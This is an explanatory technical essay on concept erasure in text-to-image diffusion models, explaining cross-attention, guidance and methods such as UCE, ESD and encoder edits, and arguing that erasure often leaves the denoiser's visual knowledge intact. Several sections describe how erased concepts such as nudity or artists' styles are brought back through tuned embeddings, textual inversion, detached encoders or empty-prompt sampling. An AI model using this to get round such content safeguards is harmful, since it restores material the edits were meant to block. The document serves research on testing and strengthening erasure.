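# Why erasing a concept through its text prompt leaves an image generator's visual knowledge of it in place

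## How a text-to-image model uses words, and what erasure changes

A text-to-image model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Concept erasure edits such a model so that it stops producing a chosen object, artistic style, person or kind of content. Developers train these models on very large collections of captioned images scraped from the internet, which include copyrighted art, explicit material and private photographs, and the trained models can reproduce all three. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) presents erasure, which changes the model itself, as an alternative to external filtering.

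Most research on erasure uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly released model from 2022. It is a latent diffusion model, which generates images in a compressed form to reduce the computation required. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced this type of model in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021).

### From prompt to picture

Suppose a user types "a church beside a lake". The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, pads the list to 77 tokens, and converts each one into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Stable Diffusion's encoder comes from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. According to the *Stable Diffusion v1 Model Card* from CompVis, the research group behind the model, the encoder passes the whole sequence of embeddings to the next stage instead of pooling them into a single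 vector.

The picture starts as noise, an array of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. This array is the starting latent. A latent is the compressed form in which the model represents an image. Stable Diffusion shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 8 and keeps four numbers per position. A 512 by 512 pixel colour image, which takes 786,432 numbers, therefore becomes a 64 by 64 by 4 latent, which takes 16,384.

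A large neural network, the denoiser, then cleans the latent step by step. At each step it outputs a noise prediction, ε(z,t,c), where z is the current latent, t is the timestep, which indicates how noisy z is, and c is the sequence of text embeddings. The prediction has the same shape as z and estimates which part of z is noise. A sampling rule uses it to compute a slightly cleaner latent, and the denoiser runs again on the result. After tens or hundreds of rounds, a clean latent remains. The decoder, one half of a separately trained autoencoder, expands that latent into pixels in a single pass.

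The training task is simpler than the results suggest. The autoencoder's other half compresses a training image into a clean latent z₀. The training program draws random noise n, picks a timestep t, and mixes the two:

zₜ = √(αₜ)·z₀ + √(1−αₜ)·n

The number αₜ sets how much of the image remains, from near 1 at the lowest noise level to near 0 at the highest. The denoiser receives zₜ, t and the caption's embeddings c, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the squared error ‖n − ε(zₜ,t,c)‖². The network has no separate store of pictures or dictionary of objects, so its weights must contain some information about how churches look for it to separate noise from a half-visible church. It can use two clues to what the image shows, the caption and the noisy image itself.

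### Where the text enters

The denoiser is a U-Net, a network that processes the latent at several resolutions, first downwards to coarse ones and then back up. Text enters it through cross-attention layers. In such a layer, every position in the image features produces a query, and every token embedding produces a key and a value:

Q = W_Q·φ(z), K = W_K·c, V = W_V·c

The symbol φ(z) stands for the features that the network has computed from the latent up to that layer, and the three W matrices are trained weights. The layer then computes

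softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V

where d is the length of each query and key. The product QKᵀ scores how well each image position matches each token. The softmax turns the scores at one position into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer adds to that position a blend of the token values in those proportions. The weights for one token, laid out over the image, form a map of where that token has influence. *A-STAR* (2023), a paper on correcting such maps, gives an example in which the maps for "cat" and "bird" pick out the regions where the two animals appear.

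The U-Net's other layers receive no text directly. Convolution layers combine each position with its neighbours. Self-attention layers use the same formula as cross-attention, but take queries, keys and values all from the image features, so that distant parts of the picture can affect one another. Text still affects these layers indirectly, because earlier cross-attention layers have already changed the features they process. But these layers can also work without any text. Rombach and colleagues trained denoisers on collections of faces, bedrooms and churches, without any conditioning, and the models generated new images of these subjects.

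A developer who wants to weaken the link between "church" and pictures of churches can change the embeddings that the text encoder produces, the matrices W_K and W_V that convert embeddings into keys and values, or the layers that process image features.

### The empty prompt and guidance

Stable Diffusion also runs on an empty prompt. The text encoder still returns 77 embeddings, made from the start and end markers and padding, though they don't describe any particular concept. Cross-attention still blends their values into the image features, because the softmax weights must add up to 1 whatever the tokens are. Erasing a concept by changing W_K or W_V can therefore also shift the model's output for the empty prompt.

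The model can handle an empty prompt because its developers trained it to. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) proposed randomly replacing the condition, here the caption, with a null token, ∅, in a fraction of training examples. One network then makes predictions both with a caption, ε(z,t,c), and without one, ε(z,t,∅). For version 1.4, CompVis lists 225,000 training steps with 10% caption dropping. That stage started from a checkpoint already trained for about 946,000 steps, for which CompVis lists no caption dropping.

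With the caption gone, the network has to predict the noise from the noisy latent alone. The guess with the smallest expected squared error is the average over every image that could lie under the noise, whatever its caption. For a perfectly trained network, marked here with a star, this gives

ε*(z,t,∅) = Σ p(c|z,t)·ε*(z,t,c)

The sum runs over all captions in the training data, and p(c|z,t) is the probability that the noisy latent z came from an image with caption c. At the start of generation, z is nearly pure noise, so these probabilities are close to the captions' frequencies in the training data. Once the outline of a church has formed in z, captions that fit a church become more probable, and the prediction without a caption comes close to the prediction with a church caption. With the empty prompt, the network therefore models the distribution of all training images, including churches.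 This distribution is the image prior. A real network only approximates the formula, and probably does so less well for the empty prompt than for captions, because few training examples came without a caption.

Developers drop captions for a practical reason, which Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card*, for a sibling checkpoint, gives as better results under classifier-free guidance. Guidance is a way to make images follow the prompt more closely. At every step the denoiser runs twice, once with the prompt and once with the empty prompt, and the sampler combines the results:

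ε̂ = ε(z,t,∅) + s[ε(z,t,c) − ε(z,t,∅)]

The bracket isolates what the prompt adds to the prediction, and the guidance scale s multiplies it. (Ho and Salimans write the same rule with a weight w, where s = 1 + w.) *Generative Models* (2026), a textbook overview, explains that at a scale of 0 the model ignores the prompt, at 1 it makes its ordinary prediction for the prompt, and above 1 it also pushes the result away from what it would produce without the prompt. Guidance has a large effect on image quality, as shown by the Fréchet Inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). On captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, Rombach and colleagues measured a distance of 23.31 without guidance and 12.63 with a scale of 1.5.

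If the user's prompt is itself empty, c equals ∅ and the two predictions are identical:

ε̂ = ε(z,t,∅) + s[ε(z,t,∅) − ε(z,t,∅)] = ε(z,t,∅)

With an empty prompt, the bracket is zero, so the guidance scale has no effect and the sampler draws from the image prior alone. Guidance also improves picture quality, so without it pictures can look poor even in an unedited model. A fair test of an erased model therefore compares its empty-prompt pictures with the original model's.

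### One starting latent, one image

In the original form of diffusion sampling, the program adds a little fresh random noise after every denoising step, so the same starting latent can lead to different pictures. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, showed that the same trained network also works with a rule that contains no randomness, known by the initials DDIM. Each step has two parts. The sampler first estimates the clean latent from the current one:

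ẑ₀ = (zₜ − √(1−αₜ)·ε(zₜ,t,c)) / √(αₜ)

This is the training mixture solved for z₀, with the predicted noise in place of the true noise. The sampler then mixes the estimate with the same predicted noise at the next, lower noise level:

zₜ₋₁ = √(αₜ₋₁)·ẑ₀ + √(1−αₜ₋₁)·ε(zₜ,t,c)

When guidance is on, ε̂ replaces ε(zₜ,t,c) in both lines. The general rule in the paper also adds fresh noise multiplied by σ, but DDIM sets σ to zero, so the only randomness is in the choice of starting latent. As Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *TINA*, a fixed model and condition map each starting noise to a single final latent, provided the guidance scale and step schedule are also fixed.

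Deterministic sampling makes the starting latent an input alongside the prompt. When Song and colleagues reused one starting latent and changed only the number of steps, the pictures kept similar high-level features, so much of what a picture shows depends on its starting latent. Determinism also helps researchers study erasure, because if the original model and an edited copy produce different pictures from the same starting latent, prompt and settings, the edit caused the difference.

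### What erasure aims at, and how researchers score it

Erasure methods intervene at different points in this process. Some fine-tune the denoiser or the text encoder, others calculate new cross-attention weights in one algebraic step, and a few leave the weights alone and adjust the embeddings or the guidance while the model runs. Kim and Qi describe the shared goal of these methods more broadly in their introduction than in their formal definition. In the introduction, they write that erasure "aims to systematically remove targeted concepts from a model's generative capability", which covers everything the model can produce. Their formal definition requires only that the edited model not return an image of the concept when the prompt includes it, so it doesn't cover what the model produces when no one asks for the concept by name.

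The usual test follows the formal definition. Researchers collect prompts that call for the erased concept, generate an image for each from random starting noise, and use a classifier to measure the share of images in which it detects the concept. Kim and Qi call this share the Erasure Success Rate, although a lower value means a more successful erasure. For objects, the prompts are typically "A photo of [object class]". For explicit content, many studies use I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts written by real users, and for artistic styles they use standard lists of prompts that mention the artist. Researchers also check whether erasure has harmed the model's other images, usually by generating images from MS-COCO captions. They use the Fréchet Inception distance to measure image quality and the CLIP score to measure how well each image matches its prompt.

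Suppose an edited model receives 500 prompts for a church and the classifier finds a church in 10 of the pictures, a score of 2%. At least two different edits could produce that score. One might have altered the denoiser so thoroughly that it can no longer complete a church from any latent, with or without a caption. The other might have changed only the response to the word, so that the prediction for "church" now equals the prediction for the empty prompt. The bracketed term in the guidance formula is then zero, so the word steers the picture no more than a blank prompt would, and churches appear only as often as they do in the image prior. This second edit would leave the prediction for the empty prompt unchanged, including whatever it encodes about the look of churches.

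The standard score varies only the wording of prompts that name the concept, and leaves the starting latent to chance. Kim and Qi note that researchers can extend it by using adversarial prompts, which an attacker has tuned to bring the concept back, or by choosing the latents deliberately. A low standard score is good evidence that ordinary users who ask for a church will seldom get one, but it doesn't show whether the model has lost the concept or has only stopped producing it in response to its name.

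## The case that erasure cuts the word and leaves the image model

Xiang and colleagues argue that most erasure methods stop a model from responding to a concept's name but leave the rest of its ability to draw the concept intact. In *TINA*, published in March 2026, they write that the field "equates erasure with severing the text-to-image mapping" and has neglected the harder job of removing what the denoiser's weights encode about how the concept looks. They attribute this to a contest between attackers and developers over text inputs. Early methods weakened the response to particular words, attackers found other words or learned embeddings that brought the concept back, and developers responded with methods that withstand those too. Each round made models harder to trick with text, but developers did not test whether the denoiser could still produce the concept without text.

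The logical claim is that a model can lose every textual route to a concept but keep its visual pathway, meaning the denoiser's route from a noisy latent to an image of the concept when no text names it. The empirical claim is that existing erased models are in this state. In March, Xiang and colleagues hypothesised without qualification that such a pathway persists after erasure. In *TINA+*, an extended version from August 2026, they wrote more carefully that if erasure "primarily severs text-image mappings", the visual knowledge "may still persist". Algebra can settle the logical claim for some kinds of edit, but the empirical claim needs experiments.

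Some of the criticized papers claim to do more than change how a model responds to a word. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced a widely used method called ESD, for Erased Stable Diffusion, and wrote that it "directly removes the concept from the model's parameters". Other papers have narrower goals. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, ask that prompts containing the target concept no longer render it. Changing the word's effect can fully meet that goal, so the thesis criticizes the goal as much as the methods.

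### Two ways for an edit to depend on text

"Text-keyed" can describe which weights a method changes. An edit confined to W_K and W_V can change the picture only by changing what the text contributes, while an edit to the convolution or self-attention layers changes how the model processes the image itself.

Gandikota and colleagues made this distinction in the ESD paper, three years before *TINA*. They call the cross-attention parameters a "gateway to the prompt" and observe that other parameters tend to contribute to a concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. To illustrate this, they compare two similar pictures of cars, only one of them generated from a prompt containing the word "car". In the attention layers they plotted, self-attention contributed to the car's features in both pictures, while cross-attention's contribution depended on the word. One pair of pictures proves little,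 but it shows the mechanism the thesis relies on.

"Text-keyed" can also describe the prompts a method uses to compute its training loss. A method might be able to change every weight in the denoiser but compute its loss only for prompts that name the concept. That loss doesn't directly train the model to change its output when the prompt is empty. The output may still change as a side effect, because the same image layers serve all prompts.

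An erasure method can depend on text through the layers it changes, through the prompt used in its loss, or both. ESD-u, a variant of ESD, changes only layers outside cross-attention but computes its loss using the concept's name as the prompt. The thesis is strongest for edits that depend on text in both ways.

### UCE: new keys and values for a word

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, calculate new cross-attention matrices in one algebraic step, which takes less than a minute. Their method, UCE, looks for a matrix that sends the concept's embedding to a new key or value and sends other embeddings where they went before. Let W be one of the old matrices and W′ its replacement. Let c be the embedding of a concept in the set E to erase, v_c the output that the developer wants for it, and p an embedding in the set P to preserve. UCE minimises

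Σ_E ‖W′c − v_c‖² + Σ_P ‖W′p − Wp‖²

Setting the derivative with respect to W′ to zero gives the solution:

W′ = (Σ_E v_c·cᵀ + Σ_P W·p·pᵀ)(Σ_E c·cᵀ + Σ_P p·pᵀ)⁻¹

The inverse exists only if the vectors in E and P together span all 768 dimensions of the embedding space. Gandikota and colleagues guarantee this by adding a preservation term along each axis.

The choice of v_c determines how the word affects the image after erasure. To erase an artist's style, the developer sets v_c to the old output for a more general word such as "art". To suppress nudity, the developer sets it to the old output for the empty prompt, so that the word affects the image about as much as an empty prompt would.

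The formula becomes easier to read with one concept to erase and only the axis terms to preserve, each with weight λ. It then reduces to

W′ = W + (v_c − Wc)·cᵀ / (λ + ‖c‖²)

The output for any embedding e, whether or not e belongs to the concept, therefore changes by (v_c − Wc)·(c·e)/(λ + ‖c‖²), where c·e is the dot product. The change is larger when e points closer to the direction of c, and is zero when e is at right angles to c.

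The method works well by the usual score. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten object classes one at a time and generated 500 images per class. The classifier's average accuracy on the erased class fell from 78.2% to 2.6%, and for churches it fell from 73.8% to 8.4%. Average accuracy on the other classes went from 78.2% to 79.8%. But the test prompts name each class, so the test measures only the mapping that UCE rewrites. UCE leaves the model's convolution and self-attention weights unchanged.

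Heavy use of UCE degrades images beyond the erased concepts. After it removed 500 artists, the Fréchet Inception distance on MS-COCO captions rose from 14.49 to 72.40. This rise doesn't establish Gandikota and colleagues' claim that excessive erasure "impairs the core visual priors learned during pretraining". Every picture generated from a caption depends on W_K and W_V, so badly distorted keys and values could ruin the pictures even if the layers that process image features stayed intact.

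Researchers still edit cross-attention in this way. *TRACE* (2025) states the ideal case as a theorem. For a concept word w and a neutral word u, with embeddings e_w and e_u, the edit should make W_K·e_w equal W_K·e_u and W_V·e_w equal W_V·e_u in every cross-attention layer, so that the layers cannot distinguish the two words. *Empty SPACE* (2026) starts from UCE's objective and looks for a sparse matrix as the solution. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) builds its edit from the outputs of cross-attention during denoising, which depend on the image as well as the text. It still collects these outputs with short phrases for the concept, so its choice of prompts is still text-keyed.

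The method of Upman and colleagues, CARE, also has a closed-form solution and also acts in cross-attention, but it changes no weights. While the model runs, CARE compares the value v at each token position except the first with a value t that it recorded earlier for the target concept. It then subtracts part of v:

v′ = v − g·(⟨d,v⟩/⟨d,d⟩)·d

The gate g grows with the cosine similarity between v and t. The direction d is t with less weight on whatever the target shares with a small bank of concepts to keep. When Upman and colleagues erased Snoopy, the CLIP score for Snoopy prompts fell from 28.51 to 19.42, and pictures of Mickey Mouse and Pikachu changed less than under any of the six methods they compared. Switching CARE off restores the original model, so the stored weights still contain everything they did before.

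### ESD-x: a word that steers away from its concept

ESD uses training instead of algebra, and its target comes from Bayes' rule, which relates the images that fit a caption to all images. For a noisy latent z and a caption c,

log p(z|c) = log p(z) + log p(c|z) − log p(c)

Here p(z) is the probability of z among noisy versions of all training images, and p(c|z) is again the probability of the caption given the latent. The last term doesn't depend on z, so it disappears when one takes the gradient with respect to z. A well-trained denoiser approximates such gradients. Its prediction for the empty prompt is −√(1−αₜ)·∇log p(z), and its prediction for a caption is the same expression with p(z|c). Subtracting one from the other gives

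ε(z,t,c) − ε(z,t,∅) = −√(1−αₜ)·∇log p(c|z)

The left side is the bracket in the guidance formula, so guidance adds p(c|z), an implicit classifier that rates how well the latent fits the caption. The empty prompt contributes p(z), the image prior. The same network computes both terms, so this split describes its computation and doesn't mean that each term has its own weights.

Gandikota and colleagues want a model whose images are less likely the better they fit the concept, p′(z) ∝ p(z)/p(c|z)^η, where η sets the strength. Taking gradients turns this into a training target for the edited network ε′:

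ε′(z,t,c) ← ε(z,t,∅) − η[ε(z,t,c) − ε(z,t,∅)]

At each training step, the program generates a partly denoised latent with the edited model and the concept prompt. It then runs a frozen copy of the original model on that latent, once with the concept prompt and once with the empty prompt, and adjusts the edited model to match the combination of the two outputs on the right. Gandikota and colleagues make 1,000 such updates.

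ESD's training target is narrower than its goal. The goal, p′(z), isn't conditioned on a prompt and describes everything the model generates. The target sets only ε′(z,t,c), the model's prediction when prompted with the concept's name. Applying the goal in full would also require moving the empty-prompt prediction away from the concept, and ESD has no loss term that does this.

The ESD-x variant also ties the edit to the text through its choice of weights, because it fine-tunes only the cross-attention parameters. Gandikota and colleagues recommend it for named artistic styles and say that it erases Van Gogh's style "specifically when his name is mentioned in the prompt". They present this as an advantage because it spares other painters' styles. In their user study, 13 participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that a picture was a given artist's own work. Imitations from the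 original model averaged 3.21, compared with 1.12 after ESD-x had erased that artist and 2.92 after it had erased a different one.

ESD-x does affect prompts beyond the exact words in the loss. Gandikota and colleagues trained it on five paraphrases of the Eiffel Tower, such as "Famous Tower in Paris", and then asked for the tower by name. The tower appeared in 79 of 100 pictures from the original model and in 38 on average from the edited ones. ESD-x thus responds to meaning to some degree, presumably because related phrases have related embeddings, but the tower still appeared about half as often as before. ESD-x also had a limited effect on the I2P prompts, which seldom mention nudity outright. At strength 3, it reduced the share of images that classifiers flagged as "sexual" from 35% to 23%, while ESD-u reduced it to 12%.

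When UCE erases nudity, it aims to make the bracket in the guidance formula zero. With ESD-x, if the edited network reaches its training target and keeps its old prediction for the empty prompt, the bracket becomes −η[ε(z,t,c) − ε(z,t,∅)]. The word then pushes the picture away from its own concept, more strongly at a larger guidance scale. To do that well for "church", for example, the network has to encode what distinguishes a church from other pictures, so fully meeting the training target would be evidence that the network still has this information.

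According to *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), many later fine-tuning methods reuse the ESD loss. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) and *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) both use ESD-x as their ESD baseline, so a published score for "ESD" may come from a model with edits only to its cross-attention layers.

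### Editing the text encoder alone

Some methods retrain the text encoder and leave the denoiser's weights unchanged. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) introduces HiRM, which updates only the encoder's first block, where visual attributes originate according to earlier work, so that the encoder's final output for the concept points in a different direction. *TEA* (2026) trains the encoder to produce similar embeddings for a prompt containing the concept and an anchor prompt with the same content minus the concept. *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (2024) presents a method that updates encoder weights, including self-attention matrices.

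The denoiser is a function ε(z,t,e) of the latent, the timestep and whatever embeddings e it receives. An encoder edit changes which e a prompt produces but not the function itself, so the denoiser gives the same prediction as before for any e that someone supplies, including the original embeddings for "church". HiRM's developers also show that their edited encoder works with Flux, a different image generator, and with customised diffusion models. They present this as a practical benefit, which it is, but it also shows that the erasure is entirely in a part that a user can detach.

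Encoder edits can nevertheless resist adversarial prompts very well. The sparse-autoencoder paper reports that AdvUnlearn, a method that trains against such prompts, was most robust when it edited the text encoder and not the U-Net. The U-Net, which does the denoising, therefore kept everything it had learned.

### Why the empty prompt can give the same pictures as before

Suppose an edit changes W_K and W_V in every cross-attention layer and no other weights. Let N be the matrix whose 77 columns are the embeddings of the empty prompt, and suppose that the edit preserves the keys and values of these embeddings in every layer:

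W_K′·N = W_K·N and W_V′·N = W_V·N

Now give the original and the edited denoiser the same latent z, the same timestep t and the empty prompt. Both networks do the same calculations up to the first cross-attention layer, so the image features φ(z) that reach it are identical, and so are the queries. The keys and values are identical by assumption. The layer's output, softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V, is then identical too, and the next layers receive the same features in both networks. The same reasoning applies at each later cross-attention layer, up to the final output:

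ε′(z,t,∅) = ε(z,t,∅) for every z and every t

Under deterministic DDIM sampling, both models therefore turn the same starting latent into the same picture, whatever the guidance scale.

With the empty prompt, each starting latent that produced a church before the edit produces the same church afterwards, so churches appear in random samples exactly as often as before. Inversion, which traces an image back to a starting latent from which the model regenerates it, also gives the same results on the original and edited models when run with the empty prompt. In terms of Bayes' rule, the edit changed p(c|z) but not p(z), which still includes all the churches in the training data.

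The result guarantees only what the original model could already do, so if the original seldom drew a recognisable church from an empty prompt, the edited model will seldom draw one either. The proof also does not depend on what the edit does to other prompts, so it holds even for an edit that defeats every adversarial prompt.

### An example with three embeddings

A small example shows how an edit can stop text from steering the model towards a concept while leaving its image prior intact. Suppose each prompt is a single token and there are three embeddings: c for "church", u for another word, such as "chapel", and n for the empty prompt. Each has length 1, and they are at right angles to one another. With one token, the softmax weight is 1, so the cross-attention output is that token's value, regardless of the keys. Let each value be a pair of numbers, the first of which measures how strongly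 the text pushes the picture towards a church.

| Text input | Original value | After editing c | After editing c and u |
|---|---|---|---|
| c ("church") | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| u ("chapel") | (1.5, 0) | (1.5, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 2u | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (0, 2) |
| n (empty prompt) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The first edit gives "church" the value of the empty prompt, as UCE does for nudity. But u still has the value (1.5, 0), so an embedding twice as long, 2u, produces (3, 0), the value "church" had before the edit. A program that adjusts embeddings directly can use 2u even if no word in the vocabulary has that embedding.

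*Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) tested whether erased concepts could be recovered by learning a new embedding from example images while keeping the erased model's weights fixed. In principle, the embedding alone could supply the visual information, so the paper compared concepts that were well represented in a model's training data with concepts that were not. The technique worked significantly worse for the poorly represented concepts. Recovering a concept this way is therefore fairly good evidence that the erased model had kept information about it.

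The second edit gives u the value (0, 1) as well. Every possible text input is a mixture a·c + b·n + d·u for some numbers a, b and d, so its value is now (0, a + b + d). The first number is always zero, so no text input, even one tuned by an attacker, can push the picture towards a church. The value of n is still (0, 1), so by the argument above the empty prompt gives the same pictures as before, including pictures of churches.

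A church can appear even when the text contributes only (0, 1), which is the same value it contributes when the picture turns out to be a cat or a car. The latent differs between these cases, and the layers that turn a half-formed steeple into a finished one work on image features that neither edit changes.

### How closely real edits meet the condition

Real embeddings need not be at right angles. If n overlaps with c, with a dot product of 0.2 instead of 0, and λ is negligible, the first edit moves the value of n from (0, 1) to (0, 1) + 0.2·(−3, 1) = (−0.6, 1.2). The text side now pushes every empty-prompt picture slightly away from churches. An edit aimed at a word can therefore also make the concept rarer in the image prior, by an amount that depends on the overlap.

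UCE could limit this shift by putting the empty prompt's embeddings in the set P. In the UCE paper, Gandikota and colleagues use the empty prompt as a target for unwanted words, but they don't name it among the concepts to preserve, and in the object experiments they preserve no named concepts at all. Even the members of P are only approximately preserved, because reducing one squared error can increase another. They also compared pictures from the original and edited models on MS-COCO captions, using LPIPS, a measure of visual difference that is 0 for identical pictures. After the removal of nudity, LPIPS was 0.12 for UCE and 0.18 for ESD-x. Guided pictures depend on both the caption and the empty prompt, so these figures don't measure how much of the change came from the empty prompt.

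*Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) describes a further source of error. The text encoder mixes information between tokens, so the embedding for "Church" in "An image of Church" also contains information from the surrounding words. An edit designed to be at right angles to other concepts is therefore applied to embeddings slightly different from those used to calculate it, and the paper reports small but consistent deviations from perfect preservation of those concepts.

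At least one method meets the condition by design. *SPEED* (2025) requires that the change in the weights, multiplied by the embeddings of the start token and the empty prompt, equal zero. This constraint is meant to protect picture quality, since guidance relies on the empty prompt, but it also leaves the image prior unchanged, with the erased concept still in it. Developers who want an edit to spare unrelated pictures therefore have a practical reason to preserve the visual pathway.

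Editing the text encoder leaves the denoiser unchanged, but it may change the embeddings for the empty prompt, so that a user who types nothing gets different pictures. *TEA* includes a loss that keeps the embeddings of anchor prompts close to the original encoder's, which limits this drift but does not rule it out. Anyone who supplies the original empty-prompt embeddings can still get the original pictures.

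ESD-x fits the condition least well of the three edits. Its loss has no term for the edited model's empty-prompt prediction, so training can move that prediction in any direction that helps with the concept prompt. It also tunes the cross-attention matrix W_Q, which takes image features. If W_Q changes, the output for the empty prompt can change even when all 77 keys and values stay the same. Testing whether an ESD-x model has kept its image prior therefore requires running the original and edited models from the same latents and measuring the difference.

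*ACE* (2025) breaks the condition by design. One of its three loss terms trains the empty-prompt prediction towards a target that differs from the original model's output, so the proof does not apply to a model edited with *ACE*.

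## The case that some erasure reaches the image model

Methods without *ACE*'s loss term for the empty prompt may also change the image prior. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways in which an edited model can stop drawing a concept. In guidance-based avoidance, the model can still draw the concept, but the prompt steers generation toward something else. Destruction-based removal, which the paper defines as "reducing the unconditional likelihood of generating the target concept, potentially removing it entirely", makes the concept rarer in everything the model generates.

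They agree with Xiang and colleagues that most existing methods rely on avoidance, but disagree about the exceptions. If training on a concept's name can also lower the concept's likelihood when the prompt is empty, a method can damage the visual pathway even though its developer specified the concept only in words.

### How avoidance and removal differ

By Bayes' rule, a model generates churches for the prompt "church" when its image prior, p(z), includes churches and its implicit classifier, p(c|z), gives them a high probability of matching the prompt. Avoidance changes the classifier, while removal changes the prior.

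Suppose that when a model is given an empty prompt, 1% of its pictures show churches, 1% show castles and 98% show something else. Suppose also that the implicit classifier gives the caption "church" a probability of 0.9 for a picture of a church, 0.05 for a castle and 0.0001 for anything else. Multiplying each share by its probability and rescaling the results to total 100% gives the mixture of pictures that the model draws for "church" at a guidance scale of 1.

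| Model | Churches for "church" | Castles for "church" | Other pictures for "church" | Churches for the empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.8% | 5.2% | 1.0% | 1% |
| Avoidance (the word has no effect) | 1% | 1% | 98% | 1% |
| Removal (churches cut to one in a million) | 0.1% | 83.5% | 16.4% | 0.0001% |
| Both edits together | 0.0001% | 1% | 99% | 0.0001% |

All three edited models would do well on the standard test, but they differ in what they draw instead of a church. After avoidance, the word no longer selects anything, so the pictures vary as much as the image prior does, whereas after removal the word selects the most church-like thing the model can still draw. Only the last column shows whether the edit reached the image prior.

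### Why training on one prompt changes the output for another

Gandikota and colleagues erased object classes with ESD-u, the variant that edits only layers outside cross-attention, and used the class name as the training prompt. Any effect on images generated from the empty prompt must come from the weights that the two prompts share.

A single image layer is enough to show how this happens. Suppose the layer multiplies a feature vector x by a matrix W. For one noisy latent, let x_c be the features when the prompt is "church" and x_∅ the features when the prompt is empty. Training tries to make the layer output y instead of W·x_c. One gradient step of size μ on the loss ½‖W·x_c − y‖² changes the matrix to

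W′ = W − μ(W·x_c − y)·x_cᵀ

The output for the prompt "church" then changes by −μ(W·x_c − y)·‖x_c‖², and the output for the empty prompt changes by

W′·x_∅ − W·x_∅ = −μ(W·x_c − y)·(x_c·x_∅)

If x_c and x_∅ have the same length, the second change equals the first multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. With a cosine of 0.9, 90% of the correction carries over to the empty prompt.

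UCE's formula has the same structure, but its dot product is between text embeddings, and the embedding for "church" may have little in common with those of the empty prompt. In an image layer, the dot product is between image features. A latent that already shows a half-formed church has many church features whether or not the prompt contains the word, so the overlap should be large. ESD-u's training target points away from the concept, so the part of the training effect that carries over to the empty prompt also pushes its predictions away from churches.

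A real network has many layers and takes many steps, and it can learn to apply the correction only when the prompt contains the erased word. ESD-u leaves cross-attention unchanged, so the word "church" still alters the image features, and later layers can learn to change their output only when that alteration is present. The ESD loss neither rewards nor penalises limiting the correction in this way.

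ESD generates its training latents with the model being edited, so they show fewer churches as the erasure progresses. The loss then provides little direct training on latents that already contain a well-formed church. An ESD-u model might therefore seldom start a church from random noise but still finish one that is already there.

### Gradient ascent and task vectors

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. It adjusts the weights to increase the error in the predicted noise on images of the concept, which amounts to minimising

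−‖n − ε(zₜ,t,c)‖²

Gradient ascent raises a diffusion model's error on noisy versions of an image. That error roughly measures how improbable the image is under the model, so raising it lowers the image's probability. The captions still name the concept, but the weights that change are used for every prompt. Unlike ESD, gradient ascent keeps training on noisy pictures of the concept throughout the erasure.

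The error can grow without limit, so the loss has no minimum, and a developer who trains for too long ruins the model. Lu and colleagues used 500 images per concept, generated with the original model, and stopped training after 60 steps, or after 10 for English springer spaniels and garbage trucks.

The task-vector method takes the opposite route. The developer first fine-tunes a copy of the denoiser to draw the concept better, then moves the original weights in the other direction. If θ stands for the original weights and θ_f for the fine-tuned ones, the edited weights are

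θ′ = θ − a(θ_f − θ)

The difference θ_f − θ is the task vector, and a sets the strength. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned for 200 steps and set a to 1.75.

With a single small training step, gradient ascent and subtracting a task vector would differ only in step size, because the gradient that improves the model on a concept is the exact reverse of the one that makes it worse. Over many steps they diverge. Gradient ascent recomputes its direction from a model that is getting worse, so the error and its gradient can both grow. A task vector comes from fine-tuning a model that still works normally, and that fine-tuning slows down as the error shrinks.

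SalUn and Scissorhands select individual weights instead of whole layers. SalUn computes the gradient of a forgetting loss and updates only the weights for which that gradient is large. Scissorhands resets the weights to which the loss on the unwanted data is most sensitive to random values, then retrains the model to restore its other abilities. Both methods can select weights in text layers, image layers or both, so neither can be classified simply as editing cross-attention or editing the rest of the model.

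### How well new embeddings bring the concept back

Lu and colleagues compared seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They erased 13 concepts one at a time: ten objects, such as churches, parachutes and golf balls, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. They then applied textual inversion, which learns a new embedding for the concept from pictures of it. To evaluate the generated pictures, they used a classifier for the objects and CLIP scores for the artistic styles.

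Besides the methods already described, they tested RECE, which repeats a cross-attention edit on embeddings that bring the concept back, and STEREO, which trains against adversarial text inputs. Each figure below is the share of images for which the classifier's top prediction was the object in question.

| Method | Erased concept, by name | Erased concept, after textual inversion | Concepts not erased |
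|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

All seven of these methods score below 5% on the standard test, where the prompt names the concept, so the test hardly separates them. With textual inversion, their scores range from 0.6% to 71.2%.

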